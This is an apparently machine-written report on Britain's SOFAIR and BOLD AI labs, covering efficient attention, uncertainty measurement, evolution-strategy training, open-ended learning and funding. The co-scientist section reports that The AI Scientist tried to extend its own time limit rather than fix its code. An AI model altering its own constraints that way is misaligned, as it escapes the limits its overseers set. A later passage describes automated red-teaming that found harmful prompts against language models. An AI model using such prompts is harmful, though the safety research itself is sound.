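A smaller testbed is realistic. A text model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, would take roughly 110,000 GPU hours at the efficiency Meta achieved with its smallest Llama 3.1 model. If SOFAIR has 3 million GPU hours for its first 18 months, as BOLD does, it could train more than 20 such models with different designs. Adding images and sound would take more GPU hours.

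### Why are today's models expensive to run?

A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory while it runs. The amount of memory depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. They can then round each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This normally lowers accuracy slightly at 4 bits and more below that.

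| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion parameters | 5.2 GB | 2.6 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |

A 16 GB laptop can comfortably hold the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but not at 16, because it also needs memory for its operating system and other programs. The 70-billion-parameter model is too large even at 4 bits.

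Speed is another problem. To produce each token, an ordinary transformer must read nearly all its parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A typical laptop can read about 100 GB a second, so it can produce at most six tokens a second from 16 GB of parameters, or 25 from 4 GB. An H100 reads more than 3,000 GB a second, and a data centre can read the parameters once to answer many people at once. Running even a small model at home may therefore cost more per answer than renting one.

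Long inputs need even more memory. A transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token to use in attention. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, these take up about 131 kilobytes per token. An input of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, therefore needs about 17 GB, which is more than the parameters take up at 16 bits each.

### A cheaper form of attention

Barber has already worked on the amount of computation that long inputs require. *Latte* (Dolga, Maystre and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, replaces most of the comparisons between tokens with comparisons to a fixed number of categories.

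In standard attention, the model gives each token in the text a weight according to its relevance to the current token. The weights add up to 1, so Dolga and colleagues treat them as probabilities. They write p(s | t) for the weight that token t gives to token s, and split it into two steps:

p(s | t) = Σₗ p(l | t) × p(s | l)

Here l is one of the categories, called latent states. The model works out which categories matter to the current token, and then which tokens matter within each category. In a contract, one category might collect dates and another the names of the parties, although the model learns its own categories, which may be less tidy.

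For a long text of 100,000 tokens, the method with 128 categories needs about 13 million comparisons in each layer, while standard attention needs about 5 billion. When generating text, the model can keep running totals for each category instead of storing keys and values for every token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

However, a category blurs the details of the tokens in it, so Dolga and colleagues add standard attention over the most recent 128 tokens and a recurrent layer, which carries a summary forward from one token to the next. They trained several small models on 8 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

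| Design | Parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Latte, basic version | 111 million | 21.88 |
| Recurrent layer and recent tokens only | 141 million | 18.25 |
| Mamba, a rival design from 2023 | 149 million | 17.70 |
| Latte, full version | 153 million | 17.64 |
| Standard transformer | 151 million | 17.19 |

The full version nearly matches the transformer and performs about as well as Mamba. Much of its improvement over the basic version came from the additions. The categories themselves account for a reduction of about 0.6, though that comparison slightly favours the full version because it has more parameters.

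A second experiment is more promising for a lab with a limited budget. Dolga and colleagues took Gemma, an open-weight Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, and replaced its attention with theirs. They trained only the new parts, for one day on four A100 chips, which is 96 GPU hours. On a standard collection of web text, the two models had these perplexities:

| Length of text | Original Gemma | Adapted Gemma |
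|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 10.97 | 10.14 |
| 8,000 tokens | 36.35 | 9.99 |
| 16,000 tokens | 294.18 | 10.27 |

The adapted model had extra training on the same collection, which may explain its small lead at 4,000 tokens. On another collection, the two models did equally well at that length. The adapted model's lead on longer texts is much too big for this to explain, but the original model had no extra training to help it handle them. Perplexity is also a weak test of memory, because a model can predict most words without remembering a detail from 15,000 tokens earlier. Dolga and colleagues left question answering for future work.

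*Unifying Linear-Time Attention via Latent Probabilistic Modelling* (Dolga, Maystre and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that the method is competitive with standard attention and better than existing methods of its type. It is good research, but it doesn't support the argument that companies neglect such work. All four researchers on the 2024 version listed UiPath as an affiliation, and two also listed UCL. Larger companies have also released models, including IBM's Granite 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next in 2025, that mix standard attention with alternatives that need less computation.

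The Gemma experiment also gives a reason to question SOFAIR's decision not to build on existing models, since adapting one takes far less computing than the alternatives for testing a new form of attention. The case for starting again is that an adapted model inherits the original's training data, errors and licence, and that some new designs are too different to reuse its parameters. A sensible lab might use existing models for quick tests and save its computing hours for designs that need training from scratch.

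### Measuring uncertainty

A model that could detect when its answer was likely to be wrong could warn the user or decline to answer. Gal's research is the most directly useful for this, and it mostly works with existing models.

In *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), who include Gal, try to stop one error from leading to others. A model that gives somebody the wrong profession in the first sentence of a biography may then invent a career to match. Their method checks each segment as the model writes it. If a detector flags the segment as a probable hallucination, the model discards it and tries again, so later sentences build only on text that has passed the check.

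The detector is a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. If p is the share of answers with a particular meaning, the entropy is −Σ p ln p. When a model gives a date of birth ten times, the entropy is about 0.33 if nine answers agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. The method catches guesses well but misses errors that the model makes consistently.

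Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, reports an improvement of about 20–26% in factual precision on FactScore, which checks the individual claims in a long answer. It also reports that the model gave at least as much factual information as before, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for SOFAIR. If a laptop produces 25 tokens a second and has to write ten versions of each sentence, the user gets only two or three tokens a second. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, another paper Gal co-wrote with Han, Band and colleagues, describes a method that avoids most of this computation. It predicts whether a statement is true from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally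 while writing. The method needs only one sample and performed about as well as methods that need many.

Bickford Smith, van der Wilk and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that several popular measures of uncertainty can be poor estimates of what researchers use them to measure, though they can still help in choosing which data to collect next. The paper is listed in OATML's *Inference*, a list of publications from Gal's group. SOFAIR promises models with a better sense of their own uncertainty, so it will have to choose its measures carefully.

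None of this research required a new architecture, but a new one might make it possible to track uncertainty with less computation. The University of Edinburgh's *Tuesday 17 February 2026* (2026) describes a seminar where Ben Sanati and Vaisakh Shaj Kumar presented a replacement for attention based on the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and each new measurement changes the estimate more when the uncertainty is high. Updates normally have to happen one after another, which makes training slow, but Sanati and Shaj Kumar rearranged the mathematics so that a computer can do them in parallel. Their layer matched or beat other efficient designs on tests that included tracking how a situation changes. Neither speaker is a named member of SOFAIR, but their work is close to what the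 lab says it wants.

### Reasoning and ideas from the brain

SOFAIR's architectures will be partly inspired by how the brain "integrates different kinds of thinking", according to Oxford. There are few details yet, but some of Barber's older publications, listed in ML Anthology's *Barber, David*, give an idea of what this might involve.

In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and Barber published *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, whose title refers to quick intuition and slow deliberation in psychology. They trained a program to play the board game Hex. A neural network quickly suggested moves, and a slower search used those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. They then trained the network to imitate the search, which made the next search stronger, and repeated the cycle. The program learned without human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion.

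Google DeepMind independently developed a similar method for Go, and the reinforcement learning that companies now use to improve language models' reasoning relies on a related idea. Barber's group had a good idea early, but companies had the resources to develop it, and the same could happen with anything SOFAIR publishes.

Barber has also worked on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In 2018 Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and Barber trained one network on 50 tasks in turn. After each task, they estimated how precisely training had determined the network's parameters, then penalised changes to the well-determined ones. This resembles a theory that the brain protects the connections it needs for old memories. The network's average accuracy stayed above 90% over all 50 tasks.

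But those tasks used the same small images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently each time. A language model has billions of parameters, and the tasks it learns are much less clearly separated. The result shows the approach can work in principle, but it is a long way from an assistant that learns a job over several months.

### Distributed systems

Training a model on several ordinary computers is difficult because they have to exchange so much information. In the standard method, each computer processes different data, works out how to change the parameters, and shares those changes with the others after every step. Training may take hundreds of thousands of steps. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, the changes take up 16 GB per step. Sending them takes about a third of a second on a fast data-centre connection of 400 gigabits a second, but more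 than 20 minutes on a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

One solution is to let each computer work alone for longer. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips share their changes to the model only about once every 500 steps. With eight groups, the method matched the results of standard training while communicating 500 times less. On the home connection, this would reduce the average delay to under three seconds a step, but each computer would still need enough memory to train the model.

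SOFAIR's partners have said little about which of these problems they will study. "Distributed systems" could also mean splitting a finished model across several computers that are each too small to run it. Given Wooldridge's expertise, it could instead mean several small models working together on different parts of a task. No recent result from the named investigators seems to show which direction they prefer.

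### What would SOFAIR add to existing small models?

Small open-weight models were useful before SOFAIR existed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which can reason step by step and fits in 16 GB of memory. It has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, so a laptop has much less data to read from memory. At about 4 bits per parameter, the laptop that reads 100 GB a second could in theory produce around 50 tokens a second. Google, Alibaba and others also publish models that run on laptops, and some that run on phones.

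Quantisation has progressed rapidly too. In 2021 Barber, Thomas Bird and Friso Kingma used an extreme form of it to train image-generating models in which most parameters took only one bit. These were 90–94% smaller than the ordinary versions and nearly as good by the usual measure. In 2025 Microsoft released a language model with 2 billion parameters, each limited to three values, that needs about 0.4 GB of memory.

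Openness alone would not set SOFAIR apart either. Many companies publish a model's parameters but not its training data, so other researchers cannot reproduce the model or check what it learned from. SOFAIR has promised "open-source" models, which should mean publishing more than the parameters, though the partners have not defined the term. But the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, already publishes the parameters, data and code of its OLMo models. Swiss universities did much the same in 2025 with Apertus, which comes in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

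SOFAIR would therefore need to offer something these models lack, such as a model that matches the best open one while using half the memory, or one that reliably flags uncertain answers without generating every answer ten times. Either would help a hospital or small business that wants to keep its data on its own computers, and might also reduce Britain's dependence on a few foreign suppliers, as Barber hopes.

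The fairest test would be to run SOFAIR's model and an existing one on the same computer, and compare their accuracy, hallucination rate, speed and electricity use. The existing model should be the best available on the day of the test, since companies will keep improving theirs while SOFAIR is working. Even if SOFAIR's model lost and few people used it, the research would be a scientific success if companies adopted the method behind it.

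### What exists by December 2026?

SOFAIR is still mostly a plan and a group of researchers. It has a website, according to Oxford. It has also advertised for doctoral students and postdocs, but it is not clear how many have started.

The lab does not seem to have released a model or published a paper under its own name. All the research described here predates UKRI's announcement of the lab. The most recent paper, by Li and colleagues, appeared on 2 June, three weeks before the announcement. This research is evidence that the members are capable, but not that the new funding has produced anything.

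This is not a bad sign after less than six months, much of which the lab has probably spent recruiting. The apparent lack of a public target for the testbed's size, release date, performance or hardware is more concerning, since "widely available" could mean anything from an old laptop to a £2,000 graphics card. SOFAIR may have to settle some of these questions in its plan for measuring progress, which is probably due in mid-December.

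## What does the Oxford-led lab, BOLD, plan to do?

BOLD plans to change how AI systems learn, whereas SOFAIR concentrates on how developers design them. BOLD's three research themes are training AI without backpropagation, building AI that works with people, and developing robots that learn from little data. The first is the furthest along, because some of BOLD's members had published an alternative to backpropagation and tried it on large language models before they won the grant.

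### Who runs BOLD?

Jakob Foerster, the founding director, came to Oxford in 2021 after working at Facebook AI Research and has studied how AI agents learn to cooperate and communicate, according to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*. In September 2025, Foerster's personal website still listed a second job at Meta, Facebook's parent company. It is unclear whether Foerster still has that job.

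The lab combines five existing research groups:

| Group | Head | University | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Jakob Foerster | Oxford | Agents that learn together |
| WhiRL | Shimon Whiteson | Oxford | Reinforcement learning |
| DARK | Tim Rocktäschel | UCL | Open-ended learning |
| LASP | Laura Toni | UCL | Learning and signal processing |
| AIRL | Antoine Cully | Imperial | Robots that adapt |

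Ani Calinescu, a computer scientist at Oxford, is also joining, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research*. The ELLIS advert lists Calinescu as one of five leaders but omits Whiteson, who may have a smaller part in running the lab.

BOLD's professors have merged their groups, which have more than 80 researchers between them, so that they can share infrastructure and take on problems too big for any one group. In most university partnerships, each professor spends a share of the grant on their own group. BOLD's professors want to combine academic openness with the pace of a company lab, according to the University of Oxford.

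This will be hard. A company can tell 80 people to work on one model, but BOLD has promised its fellows full academic freedom, so it will have to persuade them. The grant is also small for so many people. The full £30 million over six years would come to £62,500 a year per researcher, less than the lowest salary offered to a fellow. Most existing members must therefore depend on other grants, which have their own aims.

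### Rocktäschel's company

Rocktäschel has the most significant outside role. *Open-Endedness and World Models* (Rocktäschel, 2025) still listed Rocktäschel as the leader of Google DeepMind's open-endedness team. Since then Rocktäschel has co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a London company that aims to build AI that improves itself without human involvement. The company had reportedly raised $500 million by April (Pratty, 2026, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*), though The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* gives a higher figure. In July Amazon (2026) published details of a multi-year, $410 million agreement for Recursive to use Amazon's cloud computing. That is roughly ten times the most BOLD could receive from UKRI.

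Recursive expects to reach superintelligence through "open-ended algorithms", the same idea that gives BOLD its name. UKRI wanted research that companies were not pursuing, and open-ended learning no longer fits that description very well. BOLD can still contribute by publishing its work, which Recursive is not obliged to do. But it is unclear how Rocktäschel will divide time between the two, or who would own an idea that came from working on both.

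Rocktäschel also worked at DeepMind at the same time as Raia Hadsell, who chaired UKRI's panel. UKRI's rules may require a panellist to declare this sort of connection, but it is not evidence of favouritism, because many British AI researchers have worked at DeepMind.

Waymo, the driverless car company, bought Whiteson's start-up Latent Logic in 2019, and Whiteson then led research for Waymo in Britain.

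### What is backpropagation, and why replace it?

Backpropagation works out how much each parameter in a network contributed to an error. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then multiply the result by another. If the input is 2 and the weights are 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 6 and the output is 24. If the right answer is 20, the squared error is 4², or 16.

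The computer then works backwards:

- Raising the output slightly would increase the squared error at a rate of 2 × 4 = 8.
- The output changes by 6 for each unit of the second weight, so that weight's gradient is 8 × 6 = 48.
- The output changes by 4 × 2 = 8 for each unit of the first weight, so that weight's gradient is 8 × 8 = 64.

Both gradients are positive, so training lowers both weights a little. The method is efficient because one backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter, even if there are billions.

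However, the computer had to store the intermediate value of 6 to find the second gradient. A large model produces an enormous number of these values. Developers can discard some and recalculate them later, but this takes extra computation.

Training also requires memory for the gradients and their running averages. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, not counting intermediate values. Running the same model takes 16 GB.

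Backpropagation also requires every step in the network to respond smoothly to small changes. It therefore cannot directly train a network that uses only whole numbers, or one that calls an ordinary computer program partway through, although developers have found ways round some of these problems.

### How do evolution strategies work?

Evolution strategies are an alternative that dates from the 1960s. The computer makes many copies of a model, changes each copy's parameters slightly at random, scores the copies on a task, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, who include Foerster and Whiteson, estimate the gradient like this:

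gradient ≈ (1 ÷ Nσ) × Σᵢ vᵢ × f(μ + σvᵢ)

Here μ is the model's current parameters, vᵢ is the random change to copy i, σ sets the size of the changes, f is the score and N is the number of copies.

Suppose a model has one parameter, set to 3, and σ is 0.1. A copy with the parameter raised to 3.1 scores 5.2, and a copy with it lowered to 2.9 scores 4.8. The estimate is (5.2 − 4.8) ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 2, which is positive, so raising the parameter should improve the score. This calculation uses only the two scores, so the computer doesn't need to store intermediate values, and the model can contain any kind of step.

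Evolution strategies also work well across computers with slow connections. Each computer sends the others only its scores, rather than a change for every parameter, because the others can recreate its random changes from an agreed starting number. This could help BOLD's plan for more decentralised AI development, though each computer would still need enough memory to run the model.

This is difficult at scale because changing one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters takes nearly 17 million random numbers for every copy, and graphics chips are slow at running thousands of different models at once. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, makes the change by drawing two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplying them. The chip can then do the main calculation for all the copies at once and add a small correction for each. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion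 parameters, and up to 91% as fast as just running the model. Although each change is very simple, the sum of thousands of them can alter the matrix in any direction.

The estimate is still extremely noisy. A formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) gives the expected squared error for that matrix: with 1,000 random directions, it would be nearly 17,000 times the squared size of the true gradient. Training can still work because the errors partly cancel over many steps while the useful part adds up. The size of the changes also matters a lot. When Kaya and Hashemi made them four times larger in two small models, average scores fell by 70–100%.

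### Does it work on large models?

Evolution strategies work fairly well for fine-tuning an existing model. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO after the same amount of time on one chip. The chip could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO, because GRPO needs more memory.

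They also trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 12 hours on 32 chips, or 384 GPU hours. Its scores on three mathematics competitions were:

| Competition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13% | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 7% | 33% |
| HMMT 2025 | 11% | 13% |

These results have no GRPO comparison because GRPO needed too much memory. The choice of model also favoured EGGROLL. Sarkar and colleagues mostly used RWKV-7, a recurrent model whose memory use does not grow with text length, which leaves more memory for copies. When they fine-tuned Qwen models, which are transformers, EGGROLL performed only about as well as GRPO.

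Other researchers have had mixed results with evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested a different version on two small models. It came within 3–4 percentage points of GRPO but made the models forget other skills. Such forgetting would be a serious drawback for BOLD, which wants its training methods to make AI more stable. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also found similar accuracy but different changes to the model's parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that evolution strategies can help a model solve a wider range of problems when it has several attempts.

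Pretraining is much harder. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small network that used only whole numbers, with up to 1,048,576 copies. It needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, while a transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation, needed 3.58 (lower is better). Neither result is good, since GPT-2, a model from 2019, needs about one bit per byte on similar text. The transformer used a basic form of backpropagation rather than the improved one most developers prefer.

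EGGROLL's result took about 180 times as many GPU hours as the transformer's. A language model with 1 billion parameters might take 1,000 GPU hours to train by backpropagation. If the same ratio held at that size, BOLD could train 11 such models a year with EGGROLL, instead of 2,000 with backpropagation. The ratio may be quite different for a model that large, and Sarkar and colleagues argue that the extra computing could be worthwhile when data is scarce. But BOLD hopes to reduce computing power, memory and energy, and so far EGGROLL has clearly reduced only memory.

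EGGROLL can be improved. It normally tests each random change and its exact opposite. Kaya and Hashemi tested each change only once and compared its score with the average of the others. In about 29 hours, their version made 523 updates instead of 200 to a model with 14 billion parameters, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%.

They also found that, in an artificial example, EGGROLL's simplified changes can push a model away from the best solution. This may rarely matter in practice, and they estimate that the simplification adds only about 0.1% to the noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

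BOLD could also try other alternatives, such as forward gradients, which estimate the effect of a random change without a backward pass. Mark van der Wilk, one of SOFAIR's leading partners, co-wrote a 2026 paper on how well forward gradients and evolution strategies scale, so the two labs have a reason to work together.

### Can AI work with researchers?

BOLD's second theme includes "co-scientists", AI systems that help researchers think of ideas and test them. Foerster helped create one of the first systems to attempt the whole research process. In 2024 Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Foerster and colleagues described The AI Scientist, which generated ideas in machine learning, ran experiments and wrote papers for less than $15 each. An automated reviewer they also built rated some of the papers good enough for a leading conference.

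The system made some basic mistakes. It sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger, and when one experiment ran out of time, it tried to extend its own time limit instead of making the code faster. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it independently in 2025 and found that five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It also presented well-known techniques as new.

A second version did better. In 2025 its developers, again including Foerster, submitted three papers it had generated to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as planned. But workshops accept most of the papers they receive, and the developers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

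Those failures are a poor guide to what a similar system could do with the models of late 2026, which are much better at programming and mathematics. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, claimed in Amazon's July announcement that the company's research system "can outperform years of human optimization". Companies are investing so much in automated research that BOLD may struggle to add much by building another such system.

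Cooperation between people and AI is a more promising subject for BOLD. Foerster has worked on zero-shot coordination, in which an AI agent has to cooperate with a partner it has not encountered before. The University of Oxford calls this a crucial step towards safe coordination between humans and AI.

In 2020 Hengyuan Hu, Foerster and colleagues studied it with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored about 24 out of 25 with those copies, but less than 3 with agents from separate training runs. Each team had developed its own code, such as using a hint about red cards to mean "play your first card".

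The researchers then shuffled the colours differently for each player during training, so such codes stopped working. In games with 20 people, the new agent scored about 16 on average, while an agent trained in the usual way scored about 9. A card game is much simpler than a research project, but a co-scientist could have the same problem if it learned mainly by working with copies of itself. It might produce good results in ways its human colleagues could not follow or check.

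### How can a robot learn from little data?

BOLD's third theme is about learning under the limits that robots face. Unlike a language model, which can practise on millions of problems in a data centre, a robot has to move in real time, may break itself when it makes a mistake, and can carry only a small computer.

The best example from a member of the lab is more than ten years old. In 2015 Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues published an experiment with a six-legged robot that learned to walk again after they damaged it. It worked in three stages:

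1. Before the damage, a computer simulated an undamaged robot and built a map of about 13,000 different ways to walk, with the expected speed of each. This took about two weeks.
2. After the damage, the robot tried the gait that the map rated fastest and measured its real speed. If it was slower than expected, the robot lowered its expectations for similar gaits too.
3. The robot repeated this until it found a gait that reached at least 90% of the best speed it still expected from any other.

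The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, in less than two minutes each time, without having to diagnose the damage. A search from scratch would have taken far too many trials, but the computer had done most of the computation beforehand.

The method depends on a reasonably accurate simulation and on at least one gait in the map still working. Walking in a straight line on a flat floor is also much easier than, say, helping someone out of bed. BOLD does not seem to have published a robot experiment of its own yet.

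### What is open-ended learning?

The walking robot's map is an example of "quality-diversity", a method that looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. In *Research*, Clune groups this method with open-ended algorithms, which are meant to innovate endlessly, as evolution and human culture do.

Rocktäschel defines an open-ended system as one that produces endless sequences of things that are "novel but learnable". In 2024 Edward Hughes, Rocktäschel and colleagues made this definition precise. Imagine an observer who has seen the first t things a system produced and tries to predict a later one, number T. If L(t, T) is the observer's average error, the system is open-ended when two conditions hold:

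- **Novelty:** for any t and T, there is a later thing T′ for which L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stops watching will eventually find new things harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** if t′ is later than t but before T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). An observer who has seen more makes better predictions.

A television showing static is unpredictable, but watching it for longer doesn't make it easier to predict, so it fails the second condition. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* contrasts this with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which surprised experts and then changed how they understood the game.

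The definition doesn't require the system's output to be valuable. A program that invented more and more elaborate card games might meet both conditions but be of little use to anyone. This is one reason to combine open-ended learning with BOLD's work on human cooperation, since people can steer the search towards things they value.

An open-ended system could create its own training tasks. For example, an agent learns little from a maze it can already solve or one that is far too hard, so the system would keep making mazes just beyond the agent's ability. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) that the main problem in AI is shifting from how to learn from data to how to find useful data. According to GoodAI's *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative Culture* (2022), Foerster received a grant in 2022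 to study whether groups of agents could develop something like a culture, with skills that build on earlier ones.

Open-ended search can help with safety too. In 2024 Mikayel Samvelyan, Foerster, Rocktäschel and colleagues used a quality-diversity method to find many different prompts that made language models give harmful answers. More than 90% of the prompts worked on the models they tested. Training a model on these prompts, paired with safe answers, made it much more resistant to new prompts of this kind. The method could also help attackers, so researchers have to think carefully about what they publish.

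### Should BOLD publish everything?

BOLD has promised to release its training software, model weights, benchmarks and evaluation data. Foerster has long supported open science, including in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025).

EGGROLL is a good example of the benefits. Kaya and Hashemi, of Purdue University in Indiana, made their improved version by changing 37 lines of its public code. They didn't need to ask anyone in Oxford, and BOLD can now use their improvement for free. They also found the theoretical flaw, which the original researchers might have missed.

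The main argument against release is that it cannot be undone. If BOLD published a model that turned out to give useful advice on making a weapon, the lab could not withdraw the copies or monitor how people used them. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards with a little extra training. Evolution strategies may make this slightly easier by letting someone with only enough memory to run a model retrain it, though other cheap methods already exist.

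In 2024 Francisco Eiras, Foerster and colleagues weighed these arguments and concluded that the benefits of open-source generative AI outweighed the risks in the near to medium term. That is probably right for most of what BOLD will produce. Its language models are likely to be smaller and weaker than open models already available, so publishing them would give criminals little they can't already get.

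The case for publishing everything is weaker for a tool that finds ways round safeguards, or for an agent that can do research by itself. It would be hard to decide whether to publish a much cheaper training method. The method would help universities and small companies, and would be the sort of breakthrough the government is paying for, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model.

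BOLD wants its systems to "operate safely and effectively in the real world", but it does not seem to have published a safety policy. It would be sensible to have one before the first big release. At a minimum, BOLD could compare each model's dangerous abilities with those of existing open models and, if the new model is clearly more dangerous, have someone outside the project decide whether to delay publication.

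### What has BOLD done by December 2026?

BOLD held its launch in September and has mostly been setting itself up. Oxford's investment and technology-transfer companies will help it turn discoveries into businesses.

BOLD does not seem to have announced who got the 12 fellowships. It is also unclear how many of the 18 planned doctoral students have started.

EGGROLL is the strongest evidence that BOLD's approach could work, but it came out in November 2025, seven months before UKRI chose the lab. Foerster's and Whiteson's groups developed it jointly using Isambard-AI, with help from Nvidia and researchers in Montreal. Two of the five groups could therefore already do ambitious work together without a merger, and BOLD has not yet published anything that needed all five.

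## Is the money enough to produce a breakthrough?

The £40 million that ministers announced in March averaged less than £7 million a year, and the later £60 million averages £10 million a year for the two labs together. University groups have discovered important methods with less, so the money could be enough for a breakthrough. It probably won't be enough to prove that a method works in the largest models, or to keep its inventors if a company wants to hire them.

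### How much do AI companies spend on research?

OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.8 billion in 2024, according to audited accounts cited in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The 2025 spending works out at about £39 million a day, so the government's original £40 million would have paid for roughly one day of OpenAI's research and development.

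Much of that money pays for work the British labs won't do. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion of it, which Zitron thinks went mostly on training models. Companies also count work on existing products as research and development. But Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models it released, which leaves a lot for experiments. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for fundamental research. If it spent 1% of its 2025 total on unusual ideas, that would be about £144 million a year, or 14 times what the two labs can expect.

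Anthropic's figures are more recent but harder to compare. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.6 billion in the second. Those totals include the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first half of the year, and its $8.9 billion figure probably includes that cost too.

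Plans for data centres are far bigger, but they are a poor comparison for a research grant. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a company presentation reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The €109 billion that President Emmanuel Macron announced for France in February 2025 is also mostly for data centres and comes mostly from private investors. This money buys land, chips and electricity, and much of the computing will be used to answer customers' questions.

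### How does the scheme compare with public research abroad?

The scheme's funding is fairly normal for public research. The closest American equivalent is a project to build open models for science, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for the project over five years.

| Scheme | Funding | Average per year |
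|---|---|---|
| SOFAIR and BOLD | Up to £60m over six years | £10m |
| Ai2's open models, public share | $75m over five years | £11m |
| Ai2's open models, including Nvidia's share | $152m over five years | £23m |
| Canada's three national AI institutes (2017 plan) | C$125m over five years | about £14m |

The British figure leaves out the free supercomputer time, which would be worth roughly another £6 million to £9 million a year at market prices if both labs get their full allocation. Nvidia's share of the American project includes computing equipment, so the two schemes are closer in size than they appear in the table.

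Germany has been more ambitious. SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, has run a competition, reportedly worth €125 million (about £110 million), for teams that want to start European AI labs based on new approaches. SPRIND wants the winners to become companies and attract much larger private investment. UKRI expects its labs to attract industry money too, but it is funding university research groups, which cannot raise money by selling shares.

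Canada's plan is the best precedent for keeping researchers in universities. For a scientist with a choice of jobs, the five-year research chairs it funded are a much better offer than BOLD's 12-month fellowships.

### Are start-ups already doing this research?

UKRI asked for work "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs". That may have described a real gap a few years earlier, but by the time the competition opened, investors were putting very large sums into companies that rejected the standard approach.

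Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched AMI Labs in Paris in January 2026. AMI raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data how the physical world behaves. David Silver, a UCL professor who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round (first major investment) in European history, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Ineffable's round is about 27 times the most that either British lab can receive from UKRI.

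Kahn calls such companies "neolabs" and lists several more. Some of them overlap closely with the British labs:

| Company | What it is trying to do | Similar work at SOFAIR or BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Build AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human text | BOLD's work on reinforcement learning |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Build AI that improves itself through open-ended search | BOLD's open-ended learning |
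| AMI Labs | Build AI that understands and plans in the physical world | BOLD's robotics |
| Oak Lab | Build agents that never stop learning | Barber's earlier work on forgetting |
| Metis Reasoning | Make models' reasoning trustworthy | SOFAIR's work on uncertainty |

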